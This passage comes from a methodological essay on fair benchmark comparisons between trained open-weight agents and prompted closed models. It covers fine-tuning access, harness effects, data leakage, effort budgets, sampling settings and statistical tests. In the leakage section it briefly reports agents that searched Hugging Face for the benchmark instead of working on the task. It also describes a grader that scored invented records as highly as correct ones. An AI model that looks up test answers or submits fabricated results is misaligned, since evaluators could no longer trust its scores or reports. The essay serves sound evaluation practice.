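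The gain from training is harder to isolate. Before training, the agents scored 22.2 and 25.0 with GPT-4o as their planner. The increases of 7.5 and 9.4 points therefore combine the effects of the new data and of replacing GPT-4o's plans. These increases could understate what the agents learned, since the untrained agents might have scored much lower without GPT-4o.

The same training made little difference on two benchmarks from other groups. Success rates on AndroidControl rose by an average of 0.46 points for OS-Atlas and 0.40 for UGround. On OmniAct, they rose by 0.73 and 0.30. Bu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better decisions about which action to take, but confirming gains this small would take several training runs. The contrast with OmniBench also fits the argument about practice, because only OmniBench's tasks came from the same pipeline as the training data.

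Bu and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the same two agents. They added to the training examples a statement of each task's overall purpose, such as creating a presentation to introduce someone. Average planning scores rose from 28.6 to 30.3 for OS-Atlas and from 32.3 to 33.5 for UGround. Both gains are small, but seeing a gain in both agents is better evidence that the change in data helped than a larger gain in one agent would be, because a quirk of a single base model is less likely to explain it.

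## What cannot be matched or seen in closed models

An evaluator can give an open-weight model any training they can pay for, but can usually give a closed model only a prompt. Most published comparisons between the two therefore set an agent that its makers trained for the task, often with the same tools as in the test, against a model that has only a description of those tools. The gap between the scores is the sum of two other gaps:

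S(open, trained) − S(closed, prompted) = [S(open, trained) − S(open, prompted)] + [S(open, prompted) − S(closed, prompted)]

The first bracket is what training added to the open model. The second is the difference between the two models when both have only a prompt. For the protein agent that scored about the same as GPT-5.5, the calculation is 0.2 = 46.9 − 46.7, so a large gain from training almost exactly offset the open model's large deficit.

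The comparison lacks a fourth score, S(closed, trained). If the same training had added more than 0.2 points to GPT-5.5's score, GPT-5.5 would have won.

The label "prompted" describes only what the evaluator did. The maker of a closed model may already have trained it on thousands of similar tasks, which can give the model an advantage that nobody outside the company can measure.

### Better prompts and worked examples

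The easiest way to reduce the asymmetry is to put equal work into each model's prompt. Developers may revise a prompt dozens of times while watching their own agent, then run the closed model once with the final version. It is fairer to give each model the same number of prompt revisions on the same practice tasks, which must be separate from the test. The tool descriptions should stay fixed so that only the general instructions differ between models, and the report should include every final prompt.

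An evaluator can also put worked examples from the open agent's training set in the closed model's prompt. These show the expected answer format and a sensible order of tool calls. The open base model should get the same examples. If they raise its score nearly as much as the full training did, the training probably taught it mostly the format, which the closed model can also learn from a prompt.

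Long trajectories limit this remedy. The training set in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* has 2,852 trajectories that average 52.8 turns each. Assuming 20,000 tokens per trajectory, the whole set would take about 57 million tokens. Gemini 4 Neon, one of Google's newest models, has a combined input and output limit of 1,048,576 tokens, which would hold about 52 trajectories and leave almost no room for the task.

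### Which closed models customers can still train

Some makers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the maker's servers, without giving them the weights. This is the closest an outsider can get to the missing fourth score, but by late 2026 few closed models could be fine-tuned this way.

OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers already had few models to choose from. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user wrote that customers could train only GPT-4.1 variants by imitation and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning. In April, OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

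Microsoft also offers OpenAI models through its Foundry platform, where it announced restricted access to reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft describes a version of this training in which the model calls the customer's tools while it reasons. This is closer to how many open agents are trained than imitating fixed examples is.

Google is still adding to the models that can be fine-tuned. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation) became generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Google Cloud had earlier opened it in preview for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reinforcement fine-tuning covers only Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The launch notes for the Gemini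 4 models list many features, but not fine-tuning.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers train several of Amazon's own Nova models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, in a single region. Evaluators can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on it, because it received "legacy" status in March 2026 and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* rules out new jobs on legacy models. AWS withdrew the model from that region in September.

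An evaluator can therefore train some smaller or older closed models, but not a flagship such as Gemini 4 Carbon. Training Gemini 3.8 Flash would allow a fair comparison with that model. Adding the resulting gain to Gemini 4 Carbon's score would be a guess, because the GOAT experiments showed that the same data can help two models by very different amounts.

### Why the same data is not the same training

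Even if an evaluator fine-tunes a closed model on exactly the examples the open agent learned from, the training can differ in ways the evaluator doesn't control.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three main training settings: the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier for the learning rate. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model. Training an open model often changes all of its weights instead. The multiplier applies to a rate that Google recommends, so a value of 1 doesn't correspond to any particular rate for the open model. The service also sets the default number of passes based on the size of the dataset.

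Evaluators can remove some of these differences by setting the number of passes themselves, training the open model with an adapter too, and searching equally hard for a good learning rate for both models. They can't choose the batch size or the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights), because the service has no setting for either.

Reinforcement fine-tuning leaves more of the method to the model's maker. On Google Cloud, customers supply the prompts and a reward function, and the service generates the attempts and updates the model. Customers can train by imitation first and then by reinforcement, as is done for many open agents. But researchers working on open models who propose a new reinforcement algorithm can't run it on Gemini.

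A larger uncertainty is how much relevant training the closed model had before the evaluator's training began. In the train-before-test studies, giving every model the same further training reduced such differences, but some of those models were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, so a few thousand trajectories may not be enough. If a closed model gains only two points from them, the data may be poor, or the model's maker may already have trained it in the same skills.

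### Hidden parts of a closed service

A closed model can also come with tools that run on the maker's servers. Google Cloud lists code execution, web page reading and Google search among the tools for Gemini 4 Neon. An evaluator can leave these tools off when building an agent on the model, but usually not when testing a finished research product.

Hidden software can do much of the work that a benchmark credits to the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026; a different group from the other Zhang and colleagues) found an extreme case in their own test, ComtradeBench. The agent must collect trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes fails or returns duplicates. The standard harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Agents running Kimi and Claude both averaged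 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

The grader was also faulty. It checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, so invented records scored as high as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues then left the decisions to the model and compared the submitted records with the true ones. With these changes, scores for eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were needed, because models that submit identical records get the same score from any grader. The zeros may make the weakest models' judgement look worse than it is, since the new version also required models to write out the whole set of records, and some may have failed at that.

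The researchers could find the problem because they had the harness's code. When a claim about the model concerns decisions that the harness makes, they recommend either letting the model make those decisions or calling the result a score for the whole system. With a closed product, usually only the second option is available.

Makers of closed models also tend to show only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. A correct answer with no visible reasoning could come from careful work or from a memorized test question. Even a full record of the reasoning wouldn't settle which, because a model can write a plausible derivation of an answer it has memorized. But an open model's record at least gives a reviewer something to check.

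The model behind a name can also change, as the rerun of Qwen3-Max on protein questions suggested. Many services offer dated versions, called snapshots, which evaluators should use instead of a general name such as "latest". But makers eventually retire snapshots. OpenAI plans to remove the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and the April 2025 snapshot of o3 on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders won't be able to repeat tests of those versions through the ordinary service, although OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to some customers. Saved logs and answers will be the main evidence left, so evaluators should publish them while the model is still available.

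### When the closed model taught the open one

Many open agents learn from the trajectories of a closed model, as InfoAgent did from o3. If an evaluator compares such an agent with the closed model it learned from, the agent's score partly measures how well it copied that model. The result can still be useful, because a small model that does the same work may be cheaper to run. But it is weak evidence that open developers could have reached that score without the closed model.

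A student model that outperforms its teacher may still be imitating it. Developers often discard the teacher's failed attempts before training, so the student learns from attempts that are better than the teacher's average. The student may also use the teacher's successful methods more consistently than the teacher does.

One test is to record new training trajectories from a different teacher model while keeping the questions, base model and training methods the same. If a new training method still beats an old one, its advantage probably doesn't depend on copying a particular teacher. If the advantage disappears, the first teacher's trajectories are a likely explanation for it.

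Testing a claim about training tasks requires holding the teacher fixed instead. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* does this when comparing trajectory lengths. The researchers sampled 300 tasks from each of several rival collections and ran them under the same teacher settings as their own. Trajectories from their own tasks averaged 52.8 turns, while the longest average among the rivals was 15.6, a difference that the choice of teacher can't explain. Showing that their tasks also produce better agents would require training the same base model on the same teacher's trajectories from each collection.

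Another test uses tasks that the teacher fails. In this invented example, the teacher attempts each of 200 tasks five times and never solves 80 of them:

| Model | Solved, of 120 tasks the teacher can do | Solved, of 80 tasks the teacher never solved | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34 | 6 | 20 |
| Agent A | 92 | 8 | 50 |
| Agent B | 74 | 26 | 50 |

The two agents started from the same base model and have the same overall score. The teacher can do 58 of the 60 extra tasks that Agent A solves. On tasks where the teacher never succeeded, Agent B solves 20 more than the base model. Copying successful trajectories for those tasks can't explain that gain.

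The teacher needs several attempts at each task because a single failure may be bad luck. Agent A's pattern isn't proof of copying, since the tasks the teacher fails are probably harder for every model. Copying becomes the better explanation if retraining Agent A with a different teacher shifts its successes towards the tasks that the new teacher can do. Shared mistakes can also suggest copying, because independent agents would seldom give the same unusual wrong answer.

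### Leakage through training data

Test questions can enter an agent's training data by accident, especially when developers build training tasks from public material. The pipeline in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* starts from sources such as documentation, code repositories and bug reports, which benchmark designers also use. The researchers screened their data for overlap with the benchmarks before training. With 1,535 training tasks and 12 benchmarks, comparing every pair of tasks by hand would take too long, so an audit of that size has to rely on software to find likely matches.

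Software that audits training data for overlap with test tasks finds copied text easily, but it can miss a task that someone has reworded or moved to a different setting. A report should therefore state how the audit measured similarity and how many tasks it removed. The audit covers only the new training data, so it can't show what the base model, Qwen3.5-27B, had already learned, or whether the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had trained on the test questions. For a closed model, outsiders can't audit any of the maker's training data.

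Generating new tasks makes memorisation less useful. In ComtradeBench, a task's number and a random seed determine all of its records, so an evaluator can choose a new seed and get new data with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes a model less likely to recall exact test items but doesn't stop it from learning the templates behind the tasks.

### Leakage through examples and live search

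A few-shot agent is given a few solved examples in its prompt, and these can reveal answers if they come from the test set. The few-shot agent supplied with tau-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, reportedly loaded examples that overlapped with the test set. If an evaluator used that agent only for the closed model, that model would have an unfair advantage. Using it for every model would inflate all the scores, probably by different amounts, because some models copy from examples more readily than others.

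Leaked examples can also make one harness look better than another. Zhang and colleagues found that switching among tau-bench's four supplied harnesses changed the same model's reward by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking of models. If one harness contains test answers, some of its lead may come from them. Evaluators should take examples from a separate set of tasks and run the overlap audit on both the prompt and the training data.

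Agents with live search can find answers during the test. Some agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, which hosts public datasets, instead of working on the task. Such a search doesn't prove that the agent found or used an answer, so a reviewer has to check which pages the agent opened and what it did next.

Each defence leaves some routes open:

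| Defence | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap audit | Test tasks copied into new training data or prompts | Reworded tasks and the models' earlier training |
| Newly generated tasks | Recall of exact test items | Familiarity with the templates |
| Date cutoff on search | Pages published after the chosen date | Answers that were already online, and later text the model trained on |
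| Blocked websites | Known pages with the answers | Copies on other sites |
| Private tasks | Answers on public websites | Similar public tasks |
| Log review | Visible searches for the benchmark | Remembered answers and searches hidden by the provider |

To test a closed model on private tasks, such as those in Arjmandi's comparison of harnesses, the evaluator has to send the tasks to the maker's servers. Whether they stay private then depends on the maker's data policy, so a private set is safest on its first use. Without access to the tasks, other researchers can't check them for errors or repeat the test.

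Several of these defences are harder to use when an agent searches with its provider's own tool. An evaluator who supplies the search tool can block a website for every agent and record every page returned. When the tool runs on the provider's servers, the evaluator depends on the blocking options and records the provider offers. The service may also still be able to read a stored copy of a blocked page.

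When a log review finds suspicious tasks, the evaluator should remove them for every agent and recalculate the scores. Removing them only for the agent that looked up the answer would leave the two agents with different tests. The share of tasks with leaks also limits how much those leaks can have raised the score. If reviewers find leaks on 9 of 300 tasks, the leaks can have added at most 3 percentage points, which could explain all of a 2-point lead but not a 10-point one. This limit doesn't cover leaks that the reviewers missed.

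### What a win over a prompted model supports

Suppose a trained open agent outscores a prompted closed model with the same tools, harness, budget and grader, and the checks find no leakage. The result shows at most that this agent, after this training, does better on this kind of task than the closed model did with the published prompt on the stated dates. That is enough for a company that wants to know whether training an open model could replace prompting a closed one for the same work.

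The open agent's lead doesn't show that the open model is more capable or that its makers have a better training method than the closed model's maker. The lead would survive equal training only if that training raised the closed model's score by less than the lead. A 30-point lead could withstand a much larger gain than the protein agent's 0.2-point lead, but the effect of training the closed model is unknown in both cases.

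A win for the prompted model can support a stronger conclusion, because it comes despite the open agent's extra practice. For example, GPT-4.1 had a higher success rate than the smaller Llama-3-8B on GOATBench requests that involve several services, even though Llama had been trained on the benchmark's kind of task. Only OpenAI could find out how much of GPT-4.1's lead comes from its size and how much from similar tasks in its own training.

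## Matching effort and telling a gain from noise

Two agents with the same tools, harness and training data can still score differently because one of them worked longer on each task. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters on BrowseComp-Plus. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have three settings for reasoning effort, and the researchers ran two of the models at each setting with the same prompt and search tool. With the neural search engine, they got these results:

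| Model | Effort | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Low | 13.37 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medium | 29.88 | 13.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | High | 34.58 | 23.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Low | 24.94 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medium | 37.59 | 9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | High | 42.89 | 18.4 |

Changing the effort setting raised the smaller model's score by 21 points. The larger model leads by 8 to 12 points when both use the same setting, but the smaller model at medium effort beats the larger one at low effort by 4.9 points. A table that omitted the effort setting could therefore rank the wrong model first.

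### Why no single limit is fair

Evaluators usually try to match effort by giving every agent the same limit, but each kind of limit is harder on some agents than on others:

| Limit on | Agents it tends to disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Turns | Those that take many small steps |
| Tool calls | Those whose tools do little per call |
| Tokens | Those that write long reasoning or resend a long history |
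| Time | Those whose model runs on slow or busy servers |
| Money | Those whose model has a high price |

Harnesses also count turns differently. Liu and Han set the same limit of 300 steps in three harnesses, but the limit covered only the main conversation, so any work by subagents did not count toward it.

When agents are compared under a time limit, the results partly reflect server speed. Under the same 50-step limit in Zhang and colleagues' full harness, Kimi K2.6 took 20.7 hours to run its tasks one after another, while GPT-5.4 took 2.4 hours. A time limit tight enough to affect GPT-5.4 would have stopped most of Kimi K2.6's runs.

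Token counts are a poor measure of cost. In the same experiment, GLM-5.1 used fewer tokens in the full harness than in the minimal one (24.5 million against 29.7 million) but cost more ($21.39 against $12.54). This is probably because model services discount "cached" input, which is text they have just processed. The minimal harness resends the same history at every step, so most of its input probably qualified for the discount. The discount also varies between companies. Liu and Han found one charging 29% of the full price for cached input and another charging 3%.

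An equal limit can even create a gap between agents that perform equally well without it. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 coding tasks and counted a run as failed if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens:

| Harness | Median tokens written | Solved, no token limit (%) | Solved, with limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6,400 | 82.7 | 53.5 |
| OpenCode | 7,300 | 82.9 | 49.2 |
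| mini-SWE-agent | 9,900 | 82.7 | 33.7 |

The ranking under the limit follows how much the model wrote in each harness. The researchers applied the limit afterwards, so the agents could not adapt to it. An agent that knew its limit might have finished sooner.

### Plotting score against cost

It is better to run each agent at several levels of effort and plot its score against its cost. If one agent's curve is higher throughout, that agent is the better choice at every budget tested. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the budget, and any claim of a gain should include that condition.

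The curve also shows when extra effort starts to help less. For GPT-OSS-20B, going from low to medium effort added about 12 searches per question and 16.5 points, or 1.4 points per search. Going from medium to high added another 10 searches but only 4.7 points, or about half a point per search. The number of searches is only a rough measure of computation, though, because each step of the larger model takes more of it.

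The horizontal axis should show money if the claim is about products, and it should include the cost of failed attempts. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, do this for tokens by dividing all the tokens an agent used by the number of tasks it solved. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, with 15 minutes per task:

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved (%) | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved (%) | Tokens per solved task |
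|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 28,142 | 38 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 841,201 | 46 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 1,147,740 | 46 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points. A results table that showed only the share solved would make the two harnesses look nearly interchangeable.

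However, the 40-fold ratio is probably too high. Goose's figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. Harnesses normally resend their instructions and the history at every turn, and in Liu and Han's tests even the minimal mini-SWE-agent sent 1,382 tokens in its first call. Goose's count may therefore leave out resent text that the other harnesses include. Vats and Golev name differences in token accounting as one likely cause of the gap. OpenCode also had no turn limit, while the other two harnesses stopped at 40 turns, but most of OpenCode's runs stayed below 40.

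The differences are smaller in studies that measure money. Liu and Han priced each run from the model maker's price list. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, the cheapest. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was under 10%. Arjmandi found that the neutral harness cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the makers' own harnesses, although it was unclear from the actual bills which was cheaper for the Anthropic model.

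An agent that spends more than another doesn't always solve more tasks. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), where coding agents build whole software projects from scratch, the longer and more expensive runs did not solve more tasks. A cost curve should therefore connect results only from the same agent at different levels of effort. Lewis suggests a similar experiment with several time limits, which would separate the tasks that need more time from those that need more room for the history.

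### Retries and best-of-several scores

Another way to increase effort is to attempt each task several times. Researchers score repeated attempts in three ways. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 runs, that task contributes 0.30 to its pass@1, 0.92 to its pass@5 and 0 to its pass^5.

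*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports all three for coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Comparing its pass@5 with another agent's pass@1 would give it an 18.5-point advantage.

Pass@5 also overstates what a user would get, because the benchmark's hidden tests identify the successful attempt. A user without those tests would have to find it among the five. If the harness chooses one answer itself, for example by writing and running its own tests, the result is a fair score for that system. The comparison should count the resources used by all five attempts and give the rival system the same chance to retry.

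Evaluators also need a rule for attempts that fail because a server or connection breaks. Vats and Golev count these as unsolved, while Liu and Han remove them. Removing them can leave two agents with different sets of tasks, so the comparison should use only the tasks that both completed.

### Sampling settings and model providers

A model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model at its makers' suggested temperature and again at zero. In the harness that DeepSWE-preview had trained in, these were the average scores over ten runs:

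| Temperature | Qwen3-32B (%) | DeepSWE-preview (%) | Apparent gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested by the makers (0.6 and 1.0) | 23.9 | 34.4 | +10.5 |
| Zero for both | 22.3 | 19.2 | −3.1 |

Setting both temperatures to zero would have led an evaluator to conclude that the fine-tuning did harm, even though the settings matched. It is fairer to use the temperature each model's maker suggests, or to tune it equally carefully for both models.

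Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make results repeatable, as some evaluators intend, because small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic still change some tokens. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives another reason not to change the temperature. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At zero, it might always get the first right and the second wrong. Repeating the test would then no longer average out chance variation, and the score would depend more on which questions the benchmark happened to include.

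The choice of provider also affects the scores of open-weight models. In Epoch AI's December 2025 provider tests, every model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests when busy, and Epoch AI counted these as failures after three retries. Others stopped the model at a lower token limit than they advertised.

One of these faults affects the effort setting. When Epoch AI reached GPT-OSS-120B on Amazon's service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting didn't arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the setting makes an 18-point difference to this model's score, such a fault could decide a comparison.

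The interface between an evaluator's software and the model can also affect the score. Epoch AI cites MiniMax, a Chinese developer, which reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the widely used OpenAI-style one. Before comparing an open-weight model with others, an evaluator should check that they can reproduce one of the model developer's published scores through the chosen provider. The evaluator should also report the provider, interface, temperature and effort setting.

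### Identical runs give different scores

Even if all of this matches, running the same agent twice gives two different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A developer could therefore see a three-point gain just from rerunning an unchanged agent.

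Small differences early in a run can grow. In one example at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug in Django, a web framework. Then the model planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to look through the source in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

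Many comparisons still don't measure this variation. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 pairings of models and harnesses using one counted run per task. It lists unmatched budgets and unmeasured run-to-run variation among its limitations.

Chance also enters through the choice of tasks. An agent may be ahead on these 500 bugs and behind on the next 500. Miller's formula separates the two sources. If agents A and B attempt the same n tasks, then the variance of the gap between their scores is

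(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n

Here K is the number of runs per task, σ² is an agent's average run-to-run variance on a task, and ω² is how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task. More runs per task shrink only the two σ² terms, while more tasks also shrink the ω² term.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on their benchmark takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. Those runs would show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better on similar tasks outside the benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs per pairing on a single task. This measures the variation on that task very well but can't show how the agents compare on others.

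### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, an evaluator should compare their results on each task instead of comparing only their totals. In this invented example, each agent attempts 100 tasks once:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 45 | 12 |
| A fails | 8 | 35 |

Agent A scores 57% and agent B scores 53%. The 80 tasks on which they agree tell us nothing about which is better, so the comparison rests on the other 20. If d is the share of tasks that only one agent solves, the standard error of the gap (its typical error from chance) is approximately

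√(d/n) = √(0.20/100) = 0.045, or 4.5 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so A's 4-point lead could be anything from −5 to +13. Without pairing the scores by task, the standard error would be about 7 points, so pairing makes the test more precise without extra runs.

The exact version of McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the 20 disagreements at least as unevenly as 12 to 8, which is 50%. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the split would have to be at least 15 to 5, a 10-point gap. In *Zero2Repo*, changing the harness raised the number of tasks GPT-6 Astra solved from 12 to 15 out of 17. Even if those three tasks were the only ones that changed, three flips of a fair coin would all land the same way 25% of the time.

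Another way to get an interval is the *bootstrap*. A computer draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats and keeping both agents' results for each task together, then recalculates the gap. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the interval. Vats and Golev used 10,000 draws, and the interval for their largest gap, 8 points between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5, ran from zero to 18 points. The bootstrap is especially useful for figures such as tokens per solved task, whose intervals have no simple formula, but it can't correct a figure that the harness miscounted.

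Confidence intervals must also account for repeated runs of the same task. If an agent attempts 100 tasks twice, treating the attempts as 200 separate tasks makes the interval too narrow. The same applies to groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one document. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

### How many tasks a small gain needs

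An evaluator can work out before the test how small a gain it could detect. The usual aim is 80% *power*, meaning that the test would find a real gain of the stated size four times out of five. With the 5% threshold, the number of tasks needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / gain²

For a true gain of 3 points and 20% disagreement, this gives 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 1,740 tasks. Other values give:

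| Tasks solved by only one agent | 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain | 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 | 80 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 630 | 160 |
| 30% | 5,890 | 2,620 | 940 | 240 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a 3-point gain because it assumes less variation overall and no random variation between runs, which is unrealistic for agents. With 20% disagreement and single runs, BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions, can reliably detect gains of about 4.4 points, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, gains of about 5.6 points.

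Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed, but only up to a point. If rerunning either agent in the example changed 13% of outcomes, as in Liu and Han's tests on the hardest coding tasks, run-to-run chance would account for 13 of the 20 points of disagreement, and real differences between the agents on particular tasks would account for the other 7. Five runs per task would then cut the number of tasks needed to detect a 3-point gain from 1,740 to about 840, but no number of runs could cut it below about 610. Five runs on 840 tasks also means 4,200 attempts per agent, compared with 1,740 for single runs, so adding tasks takes fewer attempts than adding runs when more tasks exist.

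### Using a rerun as the yardstick

In Liu and Han's study, a rerun changed the outcomes of about six of the 45 hardest tasks, and switching harnesses changed no more than that. All six changes would have to favour the same harness to pass the 5% threshold, so such a small test can rarely detect a harness effect. Liu and Han calculate that it would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

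Their second runs show how easily a single run can mislead. In the first run with the model HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved 26 of the 45 tasks and OpenCode solved 21. In the second, both solved 24. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of 445 tasks, the gap between the two harnesses instead grew from 0.2 points in the first run to 3.4 in the second, where OpenCode's lead was statistically significant. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. A team that had made only the second run could have published the difference as a harness effect.

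Liu and Han also checked whether each harness reliably won particular tasks. For two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on the same task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, about what chance would give.

When many pairs of agents are compared at the 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant even if no agent is better than another. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore tests every pair and makes the threshold stricter as the number of pairs grows. It includes every pair so that users can't correct for only the comparisons they choose to report.

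### Do the rankings really reverse?

These methods change how to interpret the results of Zhang and colleagues, who tested three models in three harnesses and found that a different model came first in each. For each pair of models and each pair of harnesses, they checked whether the leading model changed from one harness to the other. It did in six of nine cases, but they report no intervals for these reversals.

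The gaps behind the reversals are at most 5 points between two models in the same harness, and most are 3 points or less, over 100 tasks with two runs each. Under the assumptions above (20% disagreement, of which 13 points are run-to-run chance), the standard error of each gap is about 3.7 points. A gap would have to exceed 7 points to be distinguishable from zero, and none of these does.

A reversal is a change in the gap between two models from one harness to another. The largest change is 7.5 points: GLM-5.1 trails Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 points in the improved harness and leads by 5 in the full one. The standard error of that change is between 3.6 and 5.2 points, depending on how similarly the tasks affect the two gaps. With a standard error of 3.6, the change would be just significant at the 5% level if tested alone, but it is the largest of nine changes and would not be significant after correcting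 for that.

Six reversals out of nine is also less striking than it sounds. For each pair of models, either the same model leads in all three harnesses, which gives no reversals, or the leader in one harness differs from the leader in the other two, which gives two. Three pairs can therefore produce at most six reversals. If the three models were equally good and chance alone ordered them in each harness, six reversals would appear 47% of the time.

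The results are similar in each run. All six reversals appear in the second run. Only three are clear in the first, where GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 tied in the minimal harness and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 tied in the improved one.

However, the two runs in each pairing are closer than we would expect from the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, which suggests differences of two points or more on a test of 100 tasks. If these agents really are that steady, some of the reversals may be genuine on these tasks, but more reruns couldn't show whether they would appear on a different 100.

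The grid is good evidence that the full harness is better than the minimal one, because every model gained more from the full harness than the largest gap between any two models. It is weak evidence about which model is best in either harness, since confirming a 2-point lead between two of these models would take about 1,400 tasks even with unlimited reruns, nearly three times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

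## Auditing a published results table

Most readers can't rerun the agents in a results table, but they can usually work out which of its comparisons support the authors' claim. It helps to ask these questions in order:

1. Do the authors claim a better training method, better data, better tools, a better product or a more capable model?
2. Which rows did they run themselves, and which did they copy?
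3. In the rows that the claim depends on, do the tools, harness, training data, teacher and budget match?
4. Does any ablation change only the part that the authors credit?
5. Does an interval around the gap exclude zero?
6. What claim survives?

For the third question, a reader can mark each part "matched", "unmatched" or "undisclosed". "Undisclosed" means that the paper doesn't describe its set-up in enough detail to tell. The answer may be in the published code or in the report that a score came from, but until someone finds it, the reader should treat the part as unmatched. Benchmarks that label non-standard tools, such as AstaBench, already provide part of the answer.

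### Small trained models against closed ones

In *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models in practice environments. Each environment has a question that breaks down into sub-questions, and tools that run locally as Python functions. The software stores the answer to every sub-question, so it can reward useful tool calls without another model as judge. Ye and colleagues write that their trained 8B and 14B models "outperform the strongest available closed-source models on average".

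They tested five closed models themselves instead of copying scores: GPT-4o and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 4.0 Sonnet from Anthropic, and the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's o3, available since April 2025, is not among them, so the description "strongest available" is doubtful.

The average combines eight columns from four benchmarks. Three columns come from the researchers' own test of 200 questions, which they built with the same software as the training environments. Three come from RoTBench, which tests whether a model picks the right tool and fills in its arguments when the tool descriptions contain noise. ToolHop, which sets questions whose later steps depend on earlier answers, and tau-bench, the customer service benchmark, supply one column each. Other ways of averaging the same scores give different winners:

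| Average of | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | GPT-4o | Claude 4.0 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight columns, as published | 31.0 | 45.4 | 42.8 | 42.7 |
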